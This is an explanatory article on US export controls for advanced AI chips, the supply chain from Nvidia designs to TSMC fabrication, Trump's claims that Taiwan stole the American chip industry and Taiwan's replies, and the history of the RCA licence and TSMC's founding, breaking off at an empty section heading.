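# Advanced chip export controls and the disputes they cause between the United States, Taiwan and China

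## Who makes AI chips and how American law reaches them

Advanced chip export controls are government rules that limit who may buy the processors used to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models and the machines used to make those processors. The United States introduced the main ones in October 2022 and aimed them at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

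American companies design most advanced AI chips, factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them, and China wants to buy them or learn to make its own. This has led to two disputes. China objects to American export controls and has responded with measures of its own. The United States complains that Taiwan took over a once-American industry and should give part of it back. Both disputes depend on who does each step of chipmaking and on why American law applies to chips that may never enter the United States.

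### From design to server

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Nvidia and its rival AMD, both based in California, design chips but own no chip factories. Their engineers lay out the circuits in specialised software and send the files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Google and Amazon do much the same, mostly for chips used in their own data centres.

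AI chips differ so much in power that counting them is a poor way to compare how much computing each company supplies. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's older H100. By that measure, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for five leading designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic of AI chip sales. Google came next with 976,000, followed by AMD (226,000), Amazon (221,000) and China's Huawei (132,000, or about 3%). Such figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that uses the same unit, gives ranges for its estimates, and the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end.

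Google's position has probably improved since then. Google gets its chips through Broadcom, an American company that helps turn the designs into products. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of these chips in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. That computing power is also about twice what Google received in late 2025, but a new market share can't be calculated without matching figures for Nvidia.

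The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a twelve-inch silicon disc, and prints each layer's pattern with light. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with EUV light, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). ASML relies on suppliers such as the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, and can raise its output only gradually, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

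China is still a large customer of ASML. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, Chinese buyers bought 33% of the machines the company sold in 2025, down from 41% in 2024 but more than South Korea (25%), Taiwan (22%) or the United States (12%). The machines sold to China were for factories that make older generations of chips.

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer and denser process. The leading AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all made with processes from the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre families. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, has roughly 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, with a range of 85% to 95%. A finished 3-nanometre wafer sells for about $20,000 and yields dozens of usable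 AI dies, the bare pieces of silicon that carry the circuits.

TSMC's share of the whole foundry business is lower than the 90% figure that applies to AI chips, because that business includes many older and simpler chips. Counterpoint Research put it at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, with South Korea's Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecast only 44% for the year, using a wider definition that includes companies manufacturing their own designs.

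TSMC has competitors at the newest node. Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, some months before TSMC's first was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those chips were processors for laptops and phones. In the autumn, Counterpoint Research still thought Samsung had to improve its yield, the proportion of working chips on each wafer, before it could win more advanced orders.

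A bare die is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it running. TSMC joins the die and the memory on a shared base in a process it calls CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Virtually all high-end AI chips go through this process, and it has itself been a bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Zeng reported that by March 2026 TSMC had raised its target to 125,000.

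Three companies share the market for HBM. In the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have moved into first place. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reported that the brokerage Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has reached 10% of the market for DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, but does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM table.

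Packaging and testing take up most of the roughly ten weeks between the completion of a wafer and the sale of the finished chip. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then mount the chips on boards and install the boards in servers, along with ordinary processors, network links, power supplies and cooling. American controls cover these servers as well as the chips, since BIS has one category for the chips and another for computers that contain them.

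### Which country could stop production

Taiwan could stop the supply of new AI chips fastest. If TSMC's factories on the island closed, no other company would have the capacity to replace them. Given the ten-week lag, deliveries would dwindle within about three months. TSMC also runs a factory in Arizona, so its 90% share somewhat overstates Taiwan's control over that supply.

South Korea is nearly as important to AI chip production. SK Hynix and Samsung together supplied about 83% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026, and packaging cannot begin until the memory has arrived. Stocks would not last long if supply were interrupted. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that the portion for AI chips was mostly HBM. Even if all $3.8 billion was HBM, it would equal only about a third of global HBM purchases in the previous quarter.

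A Dutch ban on EUV exports would work more slowly. Installed machines would keep printing chips at least until they needed parts or servicing, so the ban would first affect new factories and the next process node. Germany could produce the same effect indirectly by blocking the components that Zeiss and Trumpf supply for the machines.

The United States has less control over the factories that make AI chips than over chip design and the tools those factories use. Four of the five designers in the 2025 figures are American, and they accounted for about 97% of the computing power shipped. Foundries everywhere also depend on American design software and American machines for etching, coating and inspecting wafers. Washington can therefore bar foundries that use these tools from supplying certain customers. China controls none of these steps, and its leverage comes from raw materials and the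 size of its market.

### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act makes it US policy to restrict exports of goods that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. The controls still apply to an item after it changes hands.

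The regulations define an export as a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as from Malaysia to China. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, as when a Malaysian data centre sells its servers to another company in Malaysia. All three can require an American licence. These licensing requirements are meant to prevent diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer, place or use that its licence or the law does not allow.

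To control a chip that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shanghai without ever entering the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Practically every advanced chip meets that condition. If it were the only condition, American law would govern most of the world's electronics, so BIS has narrowed the rule. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) describes several such rules, each for a particular combination of items, destinations, end users or end uses. A Taiwanese AI chip therefore comes under American control, whatever the seller's nationality, when it is powerful enough and bound for a place or buyer that one of the rules covers.

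BIS went further for chipmaking equipment in the same document. A machine built outside the United States can now fall under American law because of a component inside it, such as a chip that could not have been made without American technology. Since almost any modern machine contains chips, the United States can claim jurisdiction over equipment even if its maker bought nothing directly from an American supplier.

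BIS sorts destinations into groups. Country Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS usually adds Macau by name. A rule based only on location would be easy to evade, because a Beijing company could buy through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS therefore also requires a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

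The Entity List names organisations, rather than places, to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. For some entries, BIS adds a footnote that extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods. It created Footnote 5 in December 2024 as part of an effort to impair the production of advanced chips, and attached it to certain listed organisations. In comments on the earlier rules, exporters had urged BIS to identify the factories that made advanced chips, because each seller otherwise had to work this out alone.

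A chip that needs an export licence can still be sold abroad if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants one. The chance of getting one depends on the licence review policy for that type of application. BIS may start from a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or neither, which is called case-by-case review. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to D:5 countries and Macau. For other destinations that needed a licence, it set a presumption of approval, unless the buyer had a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau, and it kept case-by-case review for certain items. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy without changing the list of controlled chips. In January 2026 it changed the policy for some chips bound for China.

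### How BIS measures a chip

Whether a chip is powerful enough to control depends chiefly on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each value in the calculation: shorter values are less precise and quicker to process. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

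TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying speed by bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. Epoch AI points out that peak speed usually falls in proportion as bit length rises, so the product stays about the same. With 16-bit values, the H200 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is again about 15,800 (990 × 16). That is more than three times the main American threshold, which has been 4,800 since October 2023.

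TPP is calculated from a chip's specification sheet and does not account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the older H100 but runs many large models faster because it has more HBM and reads from it faster. A buyer who wants to run models rather than train them may value better memory more than extra operations per second. BIS did not control HBM as a separate product until the end of 2024.

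### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

BIS built up the controls in stages, and in each new rule it tried to close gaps that the earlier ones had left.

- October 2022: BIS required licences to send advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking machines to China, and wrote new foreign direct product rules to cover chips made abroad. It wanted to keep China from using AI for military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance, and it allowed no long notice period because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security later explained, Chinese buyers would have used the delay to stockpile.
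- October 2023: BIS simplified the performance thresholds, added the headquarters test and extended the chip controls to further countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which Washington watches for other security reasons. The main purpose was to stop buyers from getting round the 2022 rule, and a companion rule covered more chipmaking equipment.
- December 2024: BIS placed controls on HBM and on more types of chipmaking equipment, and brought in Footnote 5. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's drive for an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which would in time make controls on finished chips pointless.
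- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in the world. It applied the same requirement to the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, meaning the numbers a model learns in training and without which nobody can run it.

Unlike its predecessors, the AI Diffusion Rule treated chips sent to any country as at risk of theft or diversion. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that some risk remained even with a vetted user in an allied country with strong export controls, and cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also acknowledged that foreign users needed large numbers of chips to benefit economically from AI, and that American developers might have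 to build large data centres abroad to stay ahead. BIS therefore paired the worldwide licence requirement with exceptions for trusted buyers. It planned to judge the remaining applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

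## The American complaint against Taiwan and Taiwan's answer

The American complaint against Taiwan is about where companies make AI chips, a separate issue from the export controls on where those chips may go. Since at least 2023, Donald Trump has said that Taiwan "stole" or "took" the American chip business, and as president he wants a large part of it back. Taiwan's government replies that the two countries are partners that do different parts of the same work.

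### What Trump has said

Trump was already linking chips to Taiwan's defence in July 2023, when he was out of office. Fox News asked him whether the United States should help defend Taiwan if that meant going to war with China. He said answering would put him in "a very bad negotiating position", then said Taiwan had taken away the chip business, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

During the 2024 campaign, Trump said Taiwan "stole" the chip industry, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump claim on 'stolen' chips a misunderstanding* (2025). He also complained that Taiwan paid the United States no protection money, and remarked that the mob charges for protection. The Chinese-language broadcaster ETTV America (東森美洲電視) replayed the mob remark two years later in *川普再批台灣偷晶片 期中選前重打晶片牌*. On 13 February 2025, a few weeks after returning to office, Trump said again that Taiwan had taken the industry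 and that he wanted it back, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

Trump went into more detail on 15 May 2026, when Bret Baier of Fox News interviewed him in Beijing after his meetings with President Xi Jinping. "They stole our chip industry," he said, as quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Attacks Taiwan in Wild Fox News Exchange*. He argued that the industry would have stayed if an earlier president had put a tariff of 100% or 200% on Taiwanese-made chips sold in the United States. In the transcript published by Senate Democrats (2026), he urged Taiwan's chipmakers to move to America "because it's a heated situation". He predicted that America's share of the global industry would reach 40% to 50% before he left office, and thought it should be higher.

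In June, Trump widened the charge in a post on Truth Social, his social network. He wrote that America invented the technology the world relies on and that stupid presidents had let Taiwan and other countries steal its chip factories. This wording comes from a Spanish translation in *Trump acusa a Taiwán de "robar" la industria de semiconductores de EE.UU* (2026), published by RT en Español, a Russian state outlet.

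On 2 July Trump told CNBC that Taiwan "literally took 100 percent" of the business. He predicted that America's share of chip manufacturing would reach 40% to 60% before his term ended (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals*, 2026). He also said the chipmakers were "all moving back into this country" and added, "They're leaving Taiwan" (Chen, Lien et al., *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production*).

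Trump returned to the subject in a telephone interview with Fox News on 25 October, nine days before the midterm elections, and added a complaint about prices. He said Taiwan had made chips at absurdly low prices, pushed them into the American market and taken all of the business, according to 東森美洲電視's *川普再轟台灣偷晶片 嗆美歷任總統不夠聰明* (2026). He also said the trouble between Taiwan and China would not exist if the United States had had smart presidents, according to *川普再轟台灣「晶片100%被偷走」* (2026) by the Taiwanese broadcaster SET News (三立新聞網).

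Trump speaks much more warmly of TSMC itself. In another clip that 東森美洲電視 replayed, he called it a great company, took credit for bringing it to Arizona and said he had just spoken by phone with its chairman.

### Theft, prices, tariffs and defence

Trump tends to combine four complaints that need different evidence. Theft in the ordinary sense would mean that Taiwanese companies took designs, secrets or machines without their owners' consent. Trump identified no such case in these remarks. He told Baier instead that American chip companies "would have never left" if a tariff had stood in their way, but moving production abroad or hiring a foreign foundry is a company's own business decision.

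A milder accusation is that Taiwan built its foundry model on American know-how. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Needs Reassurances on Semiconductor Reshoring* (2025) summarised Trump's position this way. The accusation could be true even if Taiwan paid for everything it received, as it did under a 1976 licence from the American company RCA.

The figure of 100% is wrong for the chip business as a whole. It is closest to true for manufacturing the most advanced chips, which TSMC dominates, but Intel and Micron still make chips and American companies lead in design. Michael Cunningham, a senior fellow at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, put the American share of global chip revenue at more than 50% in a commentary for the center. The United States did lose a large part of its chip manufacturing.

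The complaint about prices is partly right, since Taiwan does make chips more cheaply. Cunningham himself told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the island's network of suppliers lets it produce at lower cost, higher quality and far larger scale than the United States now can. In trade law, dumping means selling abroad below the home price or below cost. A low price alone does not prove dumping, and the reports of the October interview mention no evidence of it. The main buyers of these chips are American. Cheap manufacturing in Taiwan hurts companies that run factories in the United States but helps those, such as Nvidia, that only design chips. Whether the United States gained or lost therefore depends on how much one values factories and the jobs and security that come with them.

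Trump's complaint about tariffs is with earlier presidents. If they should have taxed imported chips, Taiwan did nothing worse than sell into a market they had left open. Nobody can know whether a tariff would have kept chip factories in the United States. It would have made Taiwanese chips more expensive there, but it would not have helped American factories compete for customers in Europe or Asia, and American chip designers would have paid more for the chips they imported.

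The complaint about defence has no logical connection with chips and would apply equally if Taiwan exported none. Trump has also treated American support as something to bargain with. Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he said he was holding arms sales to Taiwan "in abeyance" and called them "a very good negotiating chip" with China. Holding back these sales fits poorly with the charge of free riding, since a country that buys weapons is paying towards its own defence.

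David Feith, a former official on the White House National Security Council, made a more careful version of the point in Taipei on 6 June. He said that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but that it would be concerning if the island invested too little in asymmetric defence (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Asymmetric defence means relatively cheap weapons, such as mobile missiles and drones, that a small country can use to inflict heavy losses on an invader.

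### Depending on an island that China claims

The best argument for moving chip production out of Taiwan is the threat from China, and it holds even if Taiwan has done nothing wrong. American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory and has not ruled out taking by force. A war or a blockade could cut off this supply, and a successful invasion could put the factories in Chinese hands. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, warned that if China took Taiwan, it could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI.

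Both American parties share this worry. Cunningham pointed out that the Biden and Trump administrations had both tried to expand chip manufacturing at home, by different methods, and he agrees with the aim. In his Stimson Center commentary he called it "inherently risky" to get more than 90% of such important parts from one place, and wrote that tension in the Taiwan Strait makes the danger worse. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic growth, told a Taipei audience in September that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability". Trump came close to making the same argument when he spoke of a "heated situation" in May and called Taiwan's position "tenuous" in July.

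People who share the worry disagree about the remedy. Some want to build factories elsewhere, so that the United States would lose less if Taiwan's stopped. Others want to work harder at preventing a war. A Wall Street Journal article, excerpted by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), leans towards the second approach. It described Taiwan as "the factory floor for U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" and argued that a country in a technological race cannot let its chief rival control the industry on which the race depends. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan to make the business case for the island's stability, both at home and in Beijing.

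A government can pursue both policies at once, but many people in Taiwan fear that the first will weaken the second. The idea of a "silicon shield" is that the world's need for Taiwan's chips deters an attack or would bring other countries to its defence. According to Cunningham, some prominent Americans say openly that the island's fate will stop mattering once enough production has moved. He thinks such talk deeply unsettles Taiwan's citizens, undermines politicians there who favour close ties with Washington, and makes pro-Beijing arguments more credible.

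Dependence on Taiwan also doesn't justify any particular target, only enough capacity elsewhere to get through an emergency. That might be much less than half of the world's chips or, for some products, more than half. Trump's target of 40% to 60% needs another justification, such as jobs or a wish to reverse industrial decline. Cunningham thought that wish explained why Trump singles Taiwan out.

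### Taiwan's reply

Taiwanese officials have given much the same answer since 2023. That year Wang Mei-hua, then the economy minister, responded to Trump's Fox News interview by pointing out that many of Taiwan's big chip customers were American and that Taiwan bought much of its chipmaking equipment from the United States. She said this made the two "partners, instead of rivals". In February 2025 the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, wrote on Facebook, without naming Trump, that the industry was complex and required a division of labour, and that no one country needed to control it. A few days later Chen Po-chih, a senior adviser to President Lai Ching-te, more directly called the theft claim a misunderstanding.

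After the May interview, a former economy minister explained the economics behind this reply in the Taipei Times (2026) using comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain by specialising in what they produce at the lowest relative cost and trading for the rest. He wrote that Taiwan's chip industry grew through specialisation and was not built on "replacing America".

Cunningham told the Central News Agency on 9 July, a week after Trump's CNBC interview, that "Taiwan didn't take America's chip business." He said TSMC's founding in 1987 spared American firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm from spending tens of billions of dollars on factories, and that they put the money into research. He thinks this is a large part of why American companies lead the industry.

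His account explains the success of American design companies well. But Trump's complaint is mostly about American manufacturers such as Intel and people who might have worked in factories that were never built, and the account deals less with them.

Taiwan also denies that its companies are leaving. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that TSMC had 16 facilities planned or under construction in Taiwan, including those for advanced packaging, and that the United States could not build anything close to that number. Cunningham said there was no chance of the American share reaching 40% to 60% by the end of Trump's term.

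President Lai gave his version on 1 September 2026 at SEMICON Taiwan, the industry's trade show in Taipei, where the guests included managers from Microsoft and Google. According to *Taiwan’s chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times, he said that Taiwan had built a complete cluster of chip companies over several decades and, on a foundation of democracy and the rule of law, had supplied the world steadily and "kept its promises". He argued that customers could trust Taiwan and did not argue about who had invented what. This answers the worry about dependence as far as Taiwan's own conduct is concerned, but it does not remove the danger from China. Lai made some allowance for that danger by promising to work with other countries to spread the risk from natural disasters, pandemics and "geopolitical shifts".

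At the same show, Lai said that Taiwanese companies were expanding abroad to "let resilience create shared prosperity", according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). Some of their executives sounded less enthusiastic. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of ASE, the world's largest chip packaging and testing company, agreed that manufacturing outside the island was politically right, but added, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

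### The argument inside Taiwan

Taiwan's leaders have a strong reason to be polite. The United States is their most important foreign backer and arms supplier, and TSMC is already investing $265 billion in Arizona. But their caution has exposed them to criticism at home, which intensified after Trump's October interview.

On 28 October Hung Meng-kai, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, asked Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung why his ministry had not formally responded to President Trump's repeated claim that Taiwan had stolen chips. Hung said the ministry had written in its own report that it hoped for a symbiotic relationship with Washington, which required mutual respect, and he asked whether Trump's claim was respectful. Lin replied that, on a careful reading, Trump sounded a little frustrated or a little envious of Taiwan, because he felt the industry could have grown up in America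 and wondered why it hadn't. Hung accused Lin of whitewashing on behalf of the United States.

The exchange appears in 凤凰网's *特朗普再提“台湾偷走芯片生意”，台外事部门负责人竟称“他是在羡慕台湾”* (2026), a mainland Chinese report that drew on Taiwan's United Daily News. It also collected mockery from Taiwanese social media. One Facebook page said that Trump had called Taiwan a thief more than ten times without a single rebuttal from Lai, and asked whether Lai was admitting it. Another compared Lin to a man who takes a beating, gets up and boasts that his attacker must be jealous. A mainland outlet has an interest in choosing the harshest comments, so they are a poor guide to what most people in Taiwan thought. Taiwanese ministers and advisers had repeatedly answered Trump's accusation, but Lai had tended to speak of reliability and partnership without addressing it.

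Beijing took a different line from both. At a regular press conference the same day, Chen Binhua, spokesman for the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused Lai's Democratic Progressive Party of selling out Taiwan's best industries and sacrificing their future to win American support for independence. Beijing is accusing Taiwan of giving away the industry that Trump says it took from America. The accusation appeals to the fear Cunningham had described, that Taiwan would lose the industry first and American protection afterwards.

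On 3 November, the day of the American midterms, Lin made his case at greater length in a Foreign Affairs article, "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan". According to a summary by Voice of America (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, he accepted that the American share of chip manufacturing was smaller than in the mid-20th century, but denied that Taiwan had weakened the American industry. He argued that Taiwan's investment in factories had lowered America's technology costs and let Silicon Valley put its designs into production quickly. He called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner and said its rise had never come at the expense of American interests.

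The article borrows an image from Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, who describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin argued that the United States needs an advantage in every layer to beat China, and that it needs Taiwan to get it. He had used the same image in June in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (Lin, 2026), which put Taiwan's share at roughly 90% of the world's AI servers and over 90% of its most advanced chips.

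Those figures support Lin's answer to the charge of theft, because they show how much American companies rely on Taiwanese work, but they don't rebut the argument about American dependence on Taiwan. The harder Taiwan is to replace, the more the United States would lose in a war over it, and the more reason it has to want factories elsewhere. Lin answers that the democracies should build secure supply chains together, which leaves open how much of the work should stay in Taiwan.

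The State Department replied to the article by email and was much friendlier to Taiwan than the president had been. Its spokesperson called Taiwan a vibrant democracy, a leader in advanced manufacturing and America's fourth-largest trading partner, and said the United States benefited from dealing with it. The spokesperson also welcomed the additional $100 billion TSMC had promised to invest in the United States. As quoted by Voice of America, the spokesperson neither repeated nor withdrew Trump's accusation.

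The United States and Taiwan disagree partly about what each owes the other, which evidence cannot settle. They also disagree about two questions of fact. The first is how Taiwan got the technology, including whether it took, bought or developed it and what American companies and officials agreed to at the time. The second is what moving production to the United States would achieve, including how much capacity could move, how soon, and whether American AI companies could then manage without the factories in Taiwan.

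## How chip technology reached Taiwan

Taiwan's chip industry grew out of a manufacturing process that a government research institute licensed in 1976 from RCA, an American electronics company. Taiwan paid for that process, so any accusation of theft would have to be about something Taiwanese companies did later.

### The RCA licence

In 1974, seven men met in a Taipei breakfast shop and outlined a plan for a chip industry, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*. One of them was Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer from RCA's research laboratories in New Jersey. Pan proposed that the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which the government had created a year earlier from three existing laboratories, should license American technology. Sun Yun-suan, the economics minister, wanted new industries because the oil crisis had cut Taiwan's growth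 from about 10% a year to 1% or 2%, and he agreed to spend $10 million.

ITRI had trouble finding a seller. Chintay Shih, one of the project's leaders, said in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011) that ITRI had sent out 28 requests for proposals. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES gives a lower figure, 14 American companies. Shih said many companies declined or replied carelessly because ITRI wanted training for its engineers as well as a process to copy. RCA agreed to the training and offered the best terms. It signed an agreement with ITRI on 5 March 1976, according to Taiwan Today, a Taiwanese government news site.

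DIGITIMES puts the licence fee at $3.5 million. The whole project cost about $10 million over four years, and ITRI had to buy all the equipment and materials itself. Shih compared the annual cost to that of building one kilometre of motorway.

Nineteen engineers left for the United States in April, and by Shih's count nearly forty eventually went. Business Next, a Taiwanese business magazine, says they stayed for six to twelve months. One group learned circuit design at RCA's headquarters. Shih's group studied manufacturing and quality control at plants in Ohio and Florida, and others went to California to arrange the purchase and testing of equipment. The trainees soon helped RCA's staff find out why chips failed. Shih thought RCA was "quite generous".

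The process they learned could make circuit features 7.5 microns (7,500 nanometres) wide. Business Next says the best American factories had reached 3 microns. The process was a version of CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a way of building circuits that uses little power. Most of the industry then preferred a faster alternative called NMOS, which RCA had also agreed to transfer. RCA gave up on NMOS halfway through because it could not compete, and ITRI asked the American company for other technology as compensation. This was the only contract dispute Shih described. CMOS later became the industry standard, so ITRI had received the more useful of the two technologies.

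ITRI used the training to build a demonstration factory that would make chips for sale. Some Taiwanese officials, and some engineers in America of Chinese and Taiwanese descent, objected that a government should encourage innovation and leave manufacturing to companies, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024). The factory still had a higher yield than RCA's plants. In 1980 ITRI set up a company, United Microelectronics (UMC), to use the technology commercially. Private investors were so wary that the government had to persuade them to take small stakes.

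### Morris Chang and the founding of TSMC

Taiwan's chip technology still lagged after ITRI licensed RCA's process. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007) that the process was probably a generation behind the best American ones when ITRI got it. By 1987, after twelve years of small-scale work with little commercial business, ITRI was two and a half generations behind.

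Chang brought a different kind of American knowledge. He grew up in China, moved to the United States at 18, studied at Harvard and MIT, and joined Texas Instruments in 1958. Within months he raised the yield on an important transistor line from almost nothing to 25–30% by working out better temperatures and pressures. The company paid for his doctorate at Stanford and later put him in charge of its semiconductor business for six years. It moved him next to its struggling consumer division and then to a staff job, where he felt "put out to the pasture". He resigned in 1983, spent about a year at another American company, General Instrument, and accepted an offer to become president of ITRI in 1985.

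A few weeks after Morris Chang arrived in Taiwan, K. T. Li, a government minister, asked him to write a plan for a new chip company within days. Chang concluded that Taiwan had little strength in research, circuit design, sales or intellectual property, and that its one potential strength was manufacturing. He therefore proposed a foundry, which would make chips for other companies and sell none of its own. He later described this as perhaps the "least evil choice". It also carried less legal risk, because most intellectual property disputes at the time concerned circuit designs rather than manufacturing processes.

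Intel, Texas Instruments and other established companies already had factories, and Chang recalled that people in the industry dismissed the idea. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, was the only significant outside investor willing to join. TSMC started in 1987 with $145 million in capital, of which Taiwan's government put up 48.3% (about $70 million) and Philips 27.6% (about $40 million), according to Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang Built TSMC Into a Chipmaking Colossus* (2026).

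### Why American designers wanted a foundry

At Texas Instruments and General Instrument, Chang had seen many engineers who wanted to start their own chip companies but could not raise enough money for a factory. If they could pay another company's factory to make their chips, they would need only enough money to design and sell them. Chang did not claim to have foreseen how many such companies would appear, saying "I only hoped for it."

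TSMC also appealed to chip designers because it was a foundry with no products of its own. Designers have to show a manufacturer their circuits and depend on it for deliveries. A manufacturer that also sells chips may be a competitor, and when its factory is full it has a strong reason to make its own products first.

TSMC still took years to win customers. At first it relied mainly on leftover orders from big chipmakers, which took the work back whenever they had spare capacity. The few chip design companies mostly used Japanese factories, which they trusted more and which had better technology. TSMC lost money in 1987 and 1990. From about 1991 the number of chip companies without factories, known as fabless companies, grew quickly, and TSMC grew with them. By 2007 fabless companies had revenues of $50 billion, according to a speaker in the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris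 Chang* (2007).

Many of these companies were American, as were some of the older manufacturers that became TSMC customers. Chang said in 2007 that Texas Instruments, his former employer, was probably among TSMC's largest customers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had stolen from it.

### America's shares of manufacturing and revenue

The United States' share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020, according to *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020), a report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies. Europe's share fell from 44% to 9% over the same period. The two organisations later put the US share for 2022 at 10%.

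The Semiconductor Industry Association says American companies had more than half of world chip sales in the early 1980s, then lost 19 percentage points of market share as Japanese companies expanded. American companies regained the lead in the 1990s and have held about half of the market for most of the time since, including just over half in 2024.

These figures can move in different directions because they measure different things. The capacity share depends on where a factory is, regardless of who owns it, so Intel's factories in Ireland count as European and TSMC's in Arizona as American. The revenue share depends on where the company that sells the finished chip has its headquarters. It leaves out foundry fees, which are already part of the chip's price.

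Suppose TSMC charges Nvidia $20,000 for a wafer that yields thirty good dies, and Nvidia sells the finished chips for $20,000 each. The wafer is made entirely in Taiwan, but the sales add $600,000 to American revenue. Nvidia pays for memory, packaging and research out of that sum, but it still earns far more than TSMC does. As more American companies outsourced production this way, America's share of manufacturing could fall while its share of revenue held up.

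The SIA and Boston Consulting Group found that American chipmaking capacity grew by 11% between 2012 and 2022, but the country's share of world capacity fell because every other major chipmaking region grew faster. The United States lost far more of its share at the leading edge. They estimated that in 2022 it had none of the world's capacity for logic chips, which carry out calculations, at nodes below 10 nanometres. South Korea had almost a third of that capacity, so Taiwan did not have all of it.

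### Why American manufacturing declined

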